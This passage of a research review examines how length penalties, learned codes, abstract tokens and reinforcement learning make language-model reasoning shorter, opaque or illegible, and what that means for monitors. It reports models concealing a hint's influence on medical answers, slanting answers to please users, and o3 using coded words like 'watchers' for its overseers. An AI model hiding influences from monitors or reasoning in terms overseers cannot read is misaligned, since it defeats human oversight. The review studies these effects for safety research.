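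When Llama-3.1-8B kept about half its reasoning tokens, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.2%. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 40.2% with 42% fewer tokens. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost less than 0.4 points on GSM8K with about 40% fewer tokens. Cutting Llama's reasoning off at half its length reduced its GSM8K accuracy to 7%, so accuracy depends heavily on which tokens are removed.

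Xia and colleagues argue that reasoning with words removed stays interpretable because a language model can restore them. Their own example gives some reason for doubt, because the restored solution to the problem about Leo contains algebra, such as M = L / 2, that the original reasoning did not. The algebra is correct and harmless here, but a model that fills gaps with plausible steps would do the same if the original steps had been strange or dishonest, and a reader of the restored version could not tell that they had been.

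### Length penalties

Reinforcement learning can make a model find its own ways to be brief. A typical reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha n$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ is a small number that the developer chooses.

Suppose a medical question comes with a note that most colleagues favour option C. The model follows the note, and C is right. One attempt takes 200 tokens, including 30 in which the model writes that it is relying on its colleagues' opinion. A second attempt omits those 30 tokens but is otherwise identical. With a length penalty of $\alpha$ = 0.001 per token, the first attempt gets a reward of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the second gets 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

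More generally, a passage of $n$ tokens raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than $\alpha n$, which here is three percentage points for 30 tokens. The penalty therefore removes repetition and pleasantries, but also honest remarks about a hint and any reasoning steps that the network can carry out within its layers. It spares calculations that the network cannot do without writing them down.

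A very small $\alpha$ may not keep the length pressure mild. GRPO, a common training method, samples several attempts at each question and compares them. As described in *Thinking Without Words*, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the two attempts above, the average is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so their scores become −1 and +1. With no length penalty, a wrong answer and a right one would get the same two scores. Once the model answers a question correctly every time, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies even a tiny difference.

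Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three published ways of rewarding brevity, which put quite different pressures on the text.

- **A fixed budget.** ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, cuts off each attempt at a set length and rewards it only if what remains contains the right answer. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, right answers that take 300 and 1,900 tokens earn the same, so the pressure stops once the reasoning fits.
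- **A target in the prompt.** L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, tells the model how many tokens to use and subtracts $\alpha|b - n|$, where $b$ is the target. If the target is 1,000, an attempt of 700 tokens loses as much as one of 1,300. A model that has nothing left to work out can raise its reward by padding.
- **A comparison within the group.** The Kimi team's penalty compares each attempt with others at the same question. Right answers of 200, 400 and 600 tokens get a bonus of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, multiplied by a constant. Wrong answers can lose for being long but never gain for being short. This pressure doesn't stop as long as the attempts differ in length.

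### Taking the written steps away

Deng and colleagues (2024) went further with stepwise internalization. They trained a model on full written solutions, then repeatedly removed some of the steps and retrained it until it went more or less straight to the answer. Unlike the memory blocks of Aichberger and Hochreiter, this method puts no blank tokens in place of the missing steps, so the network has to do the work of those steps at the positions of the question and the answer.

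Two later groups used the method as a baseline and got very different results. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. On GSM8K, the model scored 80.1% with written reasoning and 11.8% when trained on answers alone. It scored 29.6% after stepwise internalization, which therefore lost most of the benefit of written reasoning.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Qwen3-8B scored 89.8% on MATH-500 after training on written reasoning, using 1,522 tokens per question. After stepwise internalization, it scored 88.6% using 169 tokens. There was little accuracy to lose, since the same model scored 85.8% when its training left out the chain of thought. In that case it still wrote 394 tokens per question, which suggests that its answers included some working.

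The Llama result is the better guide to problems where a model really depends on its written steps. It is also what we would expect if the model has to fit each missing step into a fixed number of layers.

### Codes that stand for text

A learned code still consists of emitted tokens, which can carry results forward as words do. Su and colleagues built such a code from ordinary reasoning text using a VQ-VAE, a pair of networks trained to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns 16 tokens of text into one vector and replaces it with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, whose number becomes the code. The decoder then tries to restore the 16 tokens from the code and the question. Training adjusts both networks to bring the restored text as close to the original as possible.

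The researchers next finetuned language models on solutions that began in the new symbols and continued in plain text. They randomly varied how much of the original text the symbols replaced, from none to 256 tokens, so that the models could adapt to them.

Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 37.9% accuracy with the mixture and 33.4% with text alone, while generating only about a tenth fewer tokens. On ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, the small model GPT-2 improved from 77.5% to 96.2%, and its output fell from 49 tokens to 11.

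The remaining text seems to have been important for mathematics. When Su and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning with codes, the 8B model's average fell to 15.0%. They think the plain text helps the model connect the new symbols with what it learned in pretraining.

They also argue that their decoder eases safety concerns because it can turn the codes back into readable text. This is an advantage over a code with no decoder, but the decoder can't always restore the full text. One code distinguishes at most 1,024 cases, while two three-digit numbers have 810,000 possible combinations. If a passage contains two such numbers, the decoder has to get them from somewhere else, such as the question, or it may get them wrong. If a developer later trained the model with reinforcement learning, the model could also start using the codes differently, while the decoder would still translate them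 according to the encoder's original meanings.

### Abstract tokens

The codes in *Thinking Without Words* have no such tie to text. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and named them A to Z, then AA, AB and so on. Before answering, the model may emit a string of up to 128 of them. The software blocks all other tokens until the model ends the string or reaches the limit.

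The new tokens start with random vectors and no use. A warm-up gives them a use by running the following two steps three times.

1. **Training with a bottleneck.** The model sees a question, a full written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer cannot. It can attend only to the question and the abstract tokens. Anything in the solution that helps predict the answer therefore has to pass through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. In the first round the researchers pick these tokens at random. In later rounds the model picks them itself with the solution in view.
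2. **Training without the solution.** The model now writes abstract tokens from the question alone, and the researchers train it on the question, its own string and the correct answer. It has to learn to produce a useful string when there is no solution to copy from.

Random tokens can work in the first round because the hidden states carry the computation, much as they do at filler dots. The choice of token becomes informative only as the model learns to predict which tokens go with which problems.

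The model then goes through reinforcement learning, with a million sampled attempts. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, grades each answer from 0 to 10, and training makes the strings that led to good answers more probable. Tokens come to mean whatever helps the model answer, since no stage of training assigns them meanings or rewards the model for using them consistently.

The table compares abstract tokens with written reasoning for Qwen3-8B. Training ended with reinforcement learning in both cases. The scores are percentages, and the token counts include the answer.

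| Task | Score, written | Tokens, written | Score, abstract | Tokens, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

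Qwen3-32B gave similar results, with 94.6% on MATH-500 from 167 tokens against 95.0% from 1,832.

These figures are less dramatic than they look, for two reasons. The researchers switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so the comparison is not with the model's best written reasoning. And on AIME, the hardest of these tasks, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract. The other 3,300 or so are ordinary text in the answer, so the model had probably moved much of its working there, in readable form. It is still unclear whether a short code can replace written reasoning on very hard problems.

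### Whether the codes carry the reasoning

The abstract tokens seem to be more than filler. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with identical pause tokens instead, it scored 78.6% on MATH-500, lower than its score before training. Scores rose as the number of different abstract tokens grew, then levelled off or dipped slightly beyond about 64. This fits the theory that a token can carry a result only if the model has a choice of tokens.

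The researchers also shuffled the tokens in each string before the model answered. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model scored before this training. Shuffling the lines of a written chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11 points. So the order of the codes matters, though part of the drop may have occurred because the shuffled strings were unlike any the model had seen. Replacing the whole string with one from another question would be a better test, because the order would be familiar but the content would be wrong.

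One of the paper's examples asks how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. The written solution counts the numbers ending in 0 and those ending in 5 separately, and finds 597 and 519. The abstract version begins R, C, M, BA, Q, AD and then gives the correct total, 1,116. A reader can't tell whether the model counted the same two cases, used another method or did most of the computation inside its layers.

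The string had enough room for the two subtotals, 597 and 519. Each abstract token can carry up to 6 bits, so 128 of them can carry up to 768 bits, and the two subtotals take only about 20 bits in total.

*Thinking Without Words* doesn't translate the codes. It reports that after reinforcement learning a few tokens account for much of the use, with the token F far ahead of the rest, and compares this to how a few words dominate ordinary language. This pattern is weak evidence about meaning, because a token that appears in every kind of problem could stand for a very general idea or could be filler.

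The warm-up produces abstract strings alongside written solutions to the same problems, and a translator could learn to decode the strings from these pairs. But reinforcement learning then changes how the model uses the tokens, with no written solutions to show what changed, so the translator might be out of date by the end of training.

This difference in origin affects how researchers classify the codes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts text trained under a length penalty as an interpretable step in a model's computation, even if the penalty has made the text illegible, but does not count abstract tokens.

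### Padding or hidden work

If a model writes a quarter as much and still gets the right answer, the missing text may have been padding. Wang compared long and short chains that followed the same plan and found that the extra tokens made almost no difference, which supports this explanation. Shorter text would then help oversight, because a monitor would have less to read and the model would have fewer positions for unrelated computation.

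But the model may also have moved the missing steps into its hidden states. Larger models lose less accuracy when they write less, which could be because they pad more or because they can do more steps without writing them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. A direct test would be to look for the omitted results in the hidden states, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with the three length rewards and measured how useful the reasoning was to a reader before and after training. They used L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

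To measure faithfulness, they tested whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Three other language models saw a question, such as whether a patient has diabetes, together with the model's answer. They then had to predict its answer for a similar patient, once without and once with the model's reasoning. The score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

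where $a$ is the share of correct predictions. For the original Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised this share from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, so the score is about 30%. The table shows how the score changed, in percentage points.

| Length reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Fixed budget (ThinkPrune) | −0.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
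| Comparison within the group | +3.3 | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Target of 512 tokens (L1) | +0.8 | −7.2 | −16.6 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens (L1) | −3.5 | −7.8 | −16.8 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens (L1) | −4.6 | −6.0 | −18.2 |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but length explains little of this. The group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and made it slightly more useful. Olmo3-7B with a target of 3,000 tokens wrote nearly three times as much as that and had the largest drop in score in the table.

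Most of the damage came from inconsistency. No explanation can make a model predictable if it answers the same question differently on different tries. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of tries for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. In its reasoning, it still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably.

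This failure differs from hiding steps, but the two may be related, since a model that thinks less before deciding might decide less consistently. Training also made the reasoning text more misleading when a small change in the patient altered the model's answer. In those situations, even the original reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 cases.

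### Catching an outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect from the reasoning that something improper had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1, combining how often it flagged such answers with how often it left other answers unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

One set of questions included information about the user's opinions, to test whether the model would slant its answers to please the user. On these questions, no score fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by describing the user, with lines such as "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

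The other set was medical questions with an added sentence pointing to a wrong option, for example by claiming that most colleagues preferred it. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The influence became hidden in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence and argued for the same wrong option on clinical grounds. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but wrote as if the colleagues agreed with a conclusion the model had reached by itself, for instance "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

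The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the same model's original reasoning, not on its absolute length. Olmo3-7B with a target of 512 tokens wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after training with a fixed budget, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't rely on a minimum length to keep reasoning monitorable across models.

Some models also became easier to sway, which the monitoring score does not measure. After Olmo3-7B was trained with the group comparison, a claim about what doctors most often diagnose raised the model's chance of giving the suggested answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training.

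These results are fairly reassuring about moderate compression, but the training was a weak test because it used only competition mathematics, where the model has no colleagues to follow or users to please. There were no admissions for the length rewards to discourage, so the losses on medical questions are side effects of a habit learned on mathematics. If a developer applied a length penalty to tasks where hints or shortcuts are available, each honest mention of one would directly reduce the model's reward, as in the example of the 30 extra tokens.

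Earlier studies had mixed results, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalising word count, though their models learned to exploit flaws in the reward while reasoning in Chinese.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test long tasks in which a model acts on its own. They tried an existing set of such tasks with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete them reliably enough to evaluate. Mentioning a user's politics takes one sentence, so it can survive heavy compression, but the revealing steps of a long plan might not.

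## Reasoning text that becomes hard to read under reinforcement learning

Developers use length penalties to shorten a model's reasoning deliberately, but reinforcement learning (RL) can also change the reasoning when they reward only the final answer. Some models trained this way switch languages in mid-sentence or give ordinary words new meanings. Others produce strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In theory, tokens that the model chooses can carry results forward even if no one can read them, so it matters whether this text helps the model reach its answer.

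### Why the wording can drift

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets four right. In its reasoning, it sometimes calls the program that checks its answer "the grader" and sometimes "the watchers". By chance, three of the right attempts use "watchers" and only one of the wrong attempts does. The update makes "watchers" more probable, although the word contributed nothing. The next batch may reverse this change, but nothing in the reward favors the usual word. Over thousands of updates, the wording can drift far from normal usage, and any odd habit that helps even slightly will tend to become more common.

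Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this into a theorem. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question and $P$ gives the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human writing. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model matches $P$, and it grows when the model gives very low probability to things that people do write. They prove three results.

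1. Under RL on final answers, drift has no upper limit. A model can move as far from human writing as you like without its expected reward ever falling.
2. Under supervised finetuning, drift has a limit, because the model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts, and those texts are a fixed distance from human writing.
3. Whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward.

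Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third result that developers may be unable to make frontier models' reasoning more monitorable without harming performance. The theorem doesn't really support this, because their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model that reasons exactly as they do but gives that wrong answer only once in a thousand tries has a drift of 0.37. If it gives the wrong answer once in a million tries, its drift is 1.06, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning stays the same.

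Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that if a model wrote the common faulty reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would no longer mean what it wrote. But a model could also write, in clear English, correct reasoning that people rarely come up with. Their definition counts this as drift too, although a monitor could easily read the reasoning.

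### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

The theorems show that drift can happen but not when it will. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it happens when a model has to learn something new. If the model can already solve a task, RL only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent, and the wording can stay close to the original.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with three small models that had only been pretrained. They trained each model five times with RL and five times with supervised finetuning on written solutions. To measure legibility, they gave three other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's final answer. The legibility column gives the difference between RL and supervised finetuning, summed over ten cut-off points, for versions of the models with similar accuracy. Negative numbers mean that the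 reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after supervised finetuning.

| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after finetuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Before RL, Qwen already answered correctly about 61% of the time but often went on to invent further questions, so much of what it learned was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn nearly everything, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow. In one example, Llama confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

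This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only three models and one dataset. The finetuned models had learned to imitate GSM8K's tidy written solutions, which may make the final answer unusually easy to guess. A model that gets three quarters of its problems wrong may be hard to follow because its reasoning is confused, though matching the models on accuracy partly controls for this.

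### Switching between languages

DeepSeek reported an early case of unreadable reasoning in 2025. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained through RL on answers without first imitating written solutions, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

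Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which language mixing appears. They gave models 500 math problems in Chinese and counted switches between Chinese and English in both directions, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
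| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and ratings | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RL on answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RL on answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and ratings | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL on answers | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL on answers, with a consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Language mixing was rarest after training on human examples and ratings, which favour text in one language, and it generally rose after RL. With English questions, the reasoning models almost never switched. R1 switched more often than R1-Zero despite its consistency reward. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the most probable token instead of sampling. However, R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the other language (0.82%, compared with 0.38% for R1).

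In another model, language mixing grew steadily during RL. Attempts that mixed languages earned more reward than other attempts at the same question, so training reinforced the mixing. Some switches have an obvious use. For a division by zero, the English word "undefined" takes one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

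The researchers blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions, to test whether mixing languages helps. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The model seems to have a general tendency to switch languages, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Blocking words also forces a model to write text it normally wouldn't, which could lower accuracy even if English gives no advantage.

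The choice of language probably reflects the model's internal computation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that the mix of languages in the reasoning mirrors the mix in the hidden states. This is consistent with Brauer and colleagues' finding of Chinese words at filler positions. Mixed-language text is only a mild problem for oversight, since a bilingual reader or a language model can still follow it.

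### The vocabulary of o3

The odd words in o3's reasoning are harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more common in the reasoning. Such words appeared more often when o3 answered science questions than in tests for deception, so they were not limited to situations where the model might deceive.

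OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed o3 through part of its RL training, before any safety training, and studied its reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the scenario it had been given. Early in training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking its work. It used "Redwood", probably after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

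Finding these words took extensive manual review. A monitor can at least notice that a string like "disclaim disclaim illusions" is odd, but a sentence about an "aggregator" looks like normal English. If the test scenario takes place in a factory, a reader might think the word refers to a piece of the factory's software.

The repeated strings seem to have a different origin from the change in what words mean, which was already under way during RL. The strings are much rarer in transcripts from before o3's safety training, which included supervised finetuning on the reasoning text, and one of the researchers attributes most of them to that training.

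Even o3 could not explain its vocabulary. When a user asked it to work out the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", it tried counting letters, looking for synonyms and shifting the alphabet. It then got stuck in a loop and wrote one 14-word string of the same vocabulary 14 times, without noting that this was the kind of text it was trying to explain. The words could still be useful to the model, since a network may be able to use words in ways it can't describe.

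In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an author writes that o3's reasoning, even when read in full transcripts, often fits many mutually exclusive explanations of why the model acted as it did.

### Fourteen models compared

Jose (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, giving 14 models the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

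GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for less legible text. Text that scored 3 could be condensed but understandable, while text that scored above 5 was difficult to monitor. In one high-scoring transcript, R1's reasoning about a chemical reaction turned into phrases such as "sending guilty ethan Benzyne" before the model gave an answer.

Jose's main findings were these:

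- Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to clear prose for its answer.
- DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did. This pointed to RL as the cause.
- Reasoning usually began clearly and became less legible as it went on. It was also less legible on harder questions, even after he allowed for their longer reasoning.
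- When he cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made it answer, accuracy fell by 53%.
- When he sampled 100 responses to each question from QwQ, illegibility had almost no correlation with success (r = 0.061 on average).

The paper also reports that larger models within the same training paradigm tend to be less legible, although Jose elsewhere describes legibility as mostly unrelated to size.

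The drop in accuracy suggests that something after the cut was useful, but it doesn't show that the illegible words were. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 by 3 by writing "12 × 15 = 180, overshadow overshadow, 180 × 3 = 540". Cutting at the first "overshadow" also removes the second multiplication. The near-zero correlation is evidence against illegible text being a better way to reason, but the text could still be better than writing nothing.

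### A fault in how the model was run

Outside researchers usually access open models through hosting companies, and a badly configured server can make a model produce nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different host. Both runs used 100 questions with three responses each, and both hosts seem to have compressed the model to 8 bits.

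| Measure | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new responses scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's responses had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the answers from the new host. The illegible text apparently came from a damaged copy of the model, which was also worse at science.

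Jose replied that this was convincing, that bad hosting had contaminated his results, and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds the truncation and correlation results interesting and thinks QwQ's results may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. Hosting may also explain part of the gap between Claude and the open models. His study is now weak evidence that RL makes reasoning illegible, and very weak evidence about how often this happens.

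Using language models to score legibility has problems too. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, from April 2026, reports that different judges gave inconsistent scores and might mark text as illegible for containing Chinese words, even when the words made sense in context. It also describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

### Trying to produce unreadable reasoning

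In late 2025, a team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried to create a useful private language on purpose, which should be possible if outcome rewards easily lead to such languages. They applied RL to two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems, and varied three kinds of pressure.

A higher sampling temperature makes a model pick improbable tokens more often. The team raised it to 1.5 and added a small reward for spreading probability over many tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose, but words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared where they were irrelevant. Several of the same words turned up in separate runs. The useful reasoning between these words was still legible, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. The team saw little or no odd text on this task at a temperature of 1.3 or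 without the extra reward. In a longer run on other problems, nonsense appeared even without the extra reward and persisted when the team lowered the temperature to 1 for testing.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward when a model's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which pulls the wording back toward that model's. When researchers reversed the sign, so that the model earned more by moving away, it often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks or random tokens. This was the easiest way to earn the bonus because it left the useful reasoning unchanged. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with the reversed penalty often stayed fully readable.

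The team hoped that a tight token budget would lead to a compressed code. On a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets, the larger model used about 270 tokens when its target was 10, with 86.5% accuracy. When every problem had a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens but mostly stopped using them for useful work. A gradually shrinking budget brought the length down to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was still generally legible.

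The experiments produced readable English that helped the model reason, but no gibberish that did. Because they used small models and short training runs, they can't rule out useful gibberish in frontier models. They do show that odd text can spread without helping the model, and that a model can learn to reason despite it.

A developer training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events saw a related effect. The model's reasoning kept getting shorter, so he rewarded it for staying near a target length. The reasoning looked normal with a target of about 600 tokens, became strange at 1,000, and was complete nonsense at 1,600. He deleted most of the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model rewarded for writing more than the task needs may fill the extra length with gibberish.

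### What the odd text might be doing

Researchers have proposed several explanations for hard-to-read reasoning. The text may be an efficient private shorthand, a by-product with no function, or filler that gives the network extra positions for computation. It may also have an ordinary meaning that readers miss. These explanations predict different results if someone edits the odd passages and lets the model continue.

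| Explanation | Delete the passage | Replace it with dots | Translate it into plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the text gets longer |
| By-product | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | No meaning to translate |
| Extra positions | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | No meaning to translate |
| Reader's failure | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, and length may not change |

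Any edit could lower accuracy by giving the model text unlike its own. A good experiment would therefore also edit ordinary passages of the same length for comparison. None of the studies above made all these comparisons, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

#### Private shorthand

DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning shows that text with fewer characters may not use fewer tokens. Its developer trained it with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. On long logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model increasingly drops verbs and spaces and shortens names. But "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage of 92 tokens would take 89 with the names written out.

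A mistake in the model's occasional Chinese also suggests that its clipped style is closer to an imitation of hurried human notes than to a new language designed to save tokens. In one transcript, it writes 也不知到 where 也不知道, roughly "also don't know", would make sense. The last characters sound alike, so people often confuse them when typing Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

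This example doesn't cover o3, whose vocabulary doesn't resemble the notes people write. But o3's repeated strings are also unlikely to be efficient shorthand, since writing the same phrase 14 times adds very little information.

#### By-product

The SPAR experiments fit this explanation best, because the useful reasoning was visible between the nonsense tokens. The explanation is also consistent with many capable models from other companies writing much clearer reasoning than o3 did. If o3's vocabulary were necessary for strong performance, those models would presumably need something similar.

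Meta reported that when it trained its code model CWM with RL, gibberish usually lowered rewards and declined early, but could increase later when some successful attempts happened to contain it. Once a token appears regularly, the network can learn to attach information to it, so gibberish that began as a useless by-product could become part of the computation even if nobody rewards unreadable text.

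#### Extra positions for computation

Jose leans towards a version of this idea called vestigial reasoning, in which the odd tokens trigger further forward passes or prompt the model to take the next useful step, without stating any reasoning. This would explain why removing them might hurt performance even though they are no better than English. It would also make them similar to filler dots.

Stechly and colleagues, in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), found some evidence that reasoning text can help without being meaningful. They trained small transformers to solve mazes, using written records of a search algorithm as the reasoning. Models trained on records from unrelated mazes performed about as well as models trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

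This shows that a model can benefit from training on reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. The text the model later writes may still help it, because it chooses each token after seeing the maze. The training was also supervised, so the result is weak evidence of what RL would reinforce. Wang's finding that extra tokens hardly help a model already writing useful steps is evidence in the opposite direction.

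#### Meaning that readers miss

The word "watchers" looked like just part of o3's strange vocabulary until researchers read enough transcripts to see that it often meant whoever was checking the model. In a test for deception, it could be the most informative word in the text. A better monitor could recover such meanings if it had many transcripts from the same model.

Using another copy of the model as the monitor may not be enough. Sullivan and Koller had their RL-trained Llama and Gemma models read the reasoning of models trained from the same starting point on the same data, but with a different random seed. The RL-trained models were also worse at following one another's reasoning than their supervised counterparts were. Each run seems to have changed the reasoning text in a different way, although models this small are poor readers anyway.

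The explanations probably apply to different texts. Mixed Chinese and English mostly keeps its ordinary meaning, words like "watchers" have taken on a new meaning, and o3's long repetitions look like a by-product. Although the repetitions are useless, the rest of o3's odd language still matters because the same transcripts contain words that a monitor needs to understand.

### Newer models

Public evidence about newer models is limited because OpenAI has released few of their reasoning transcripts. The evaluation group METR published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that still contained words such as "marinade" and "illusions". According to Sullivan and Koller, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found unreadable text in the internal reasoning of frontier models.

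The clearest measurement comes from Apollo Research, which found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more common when the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The relative increase is large, but more than 99% of the tokens were still in Latin script. This measurement covers only language mixing and wouldn't detect an English word used with a new meaning.

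### Keeping the text readable

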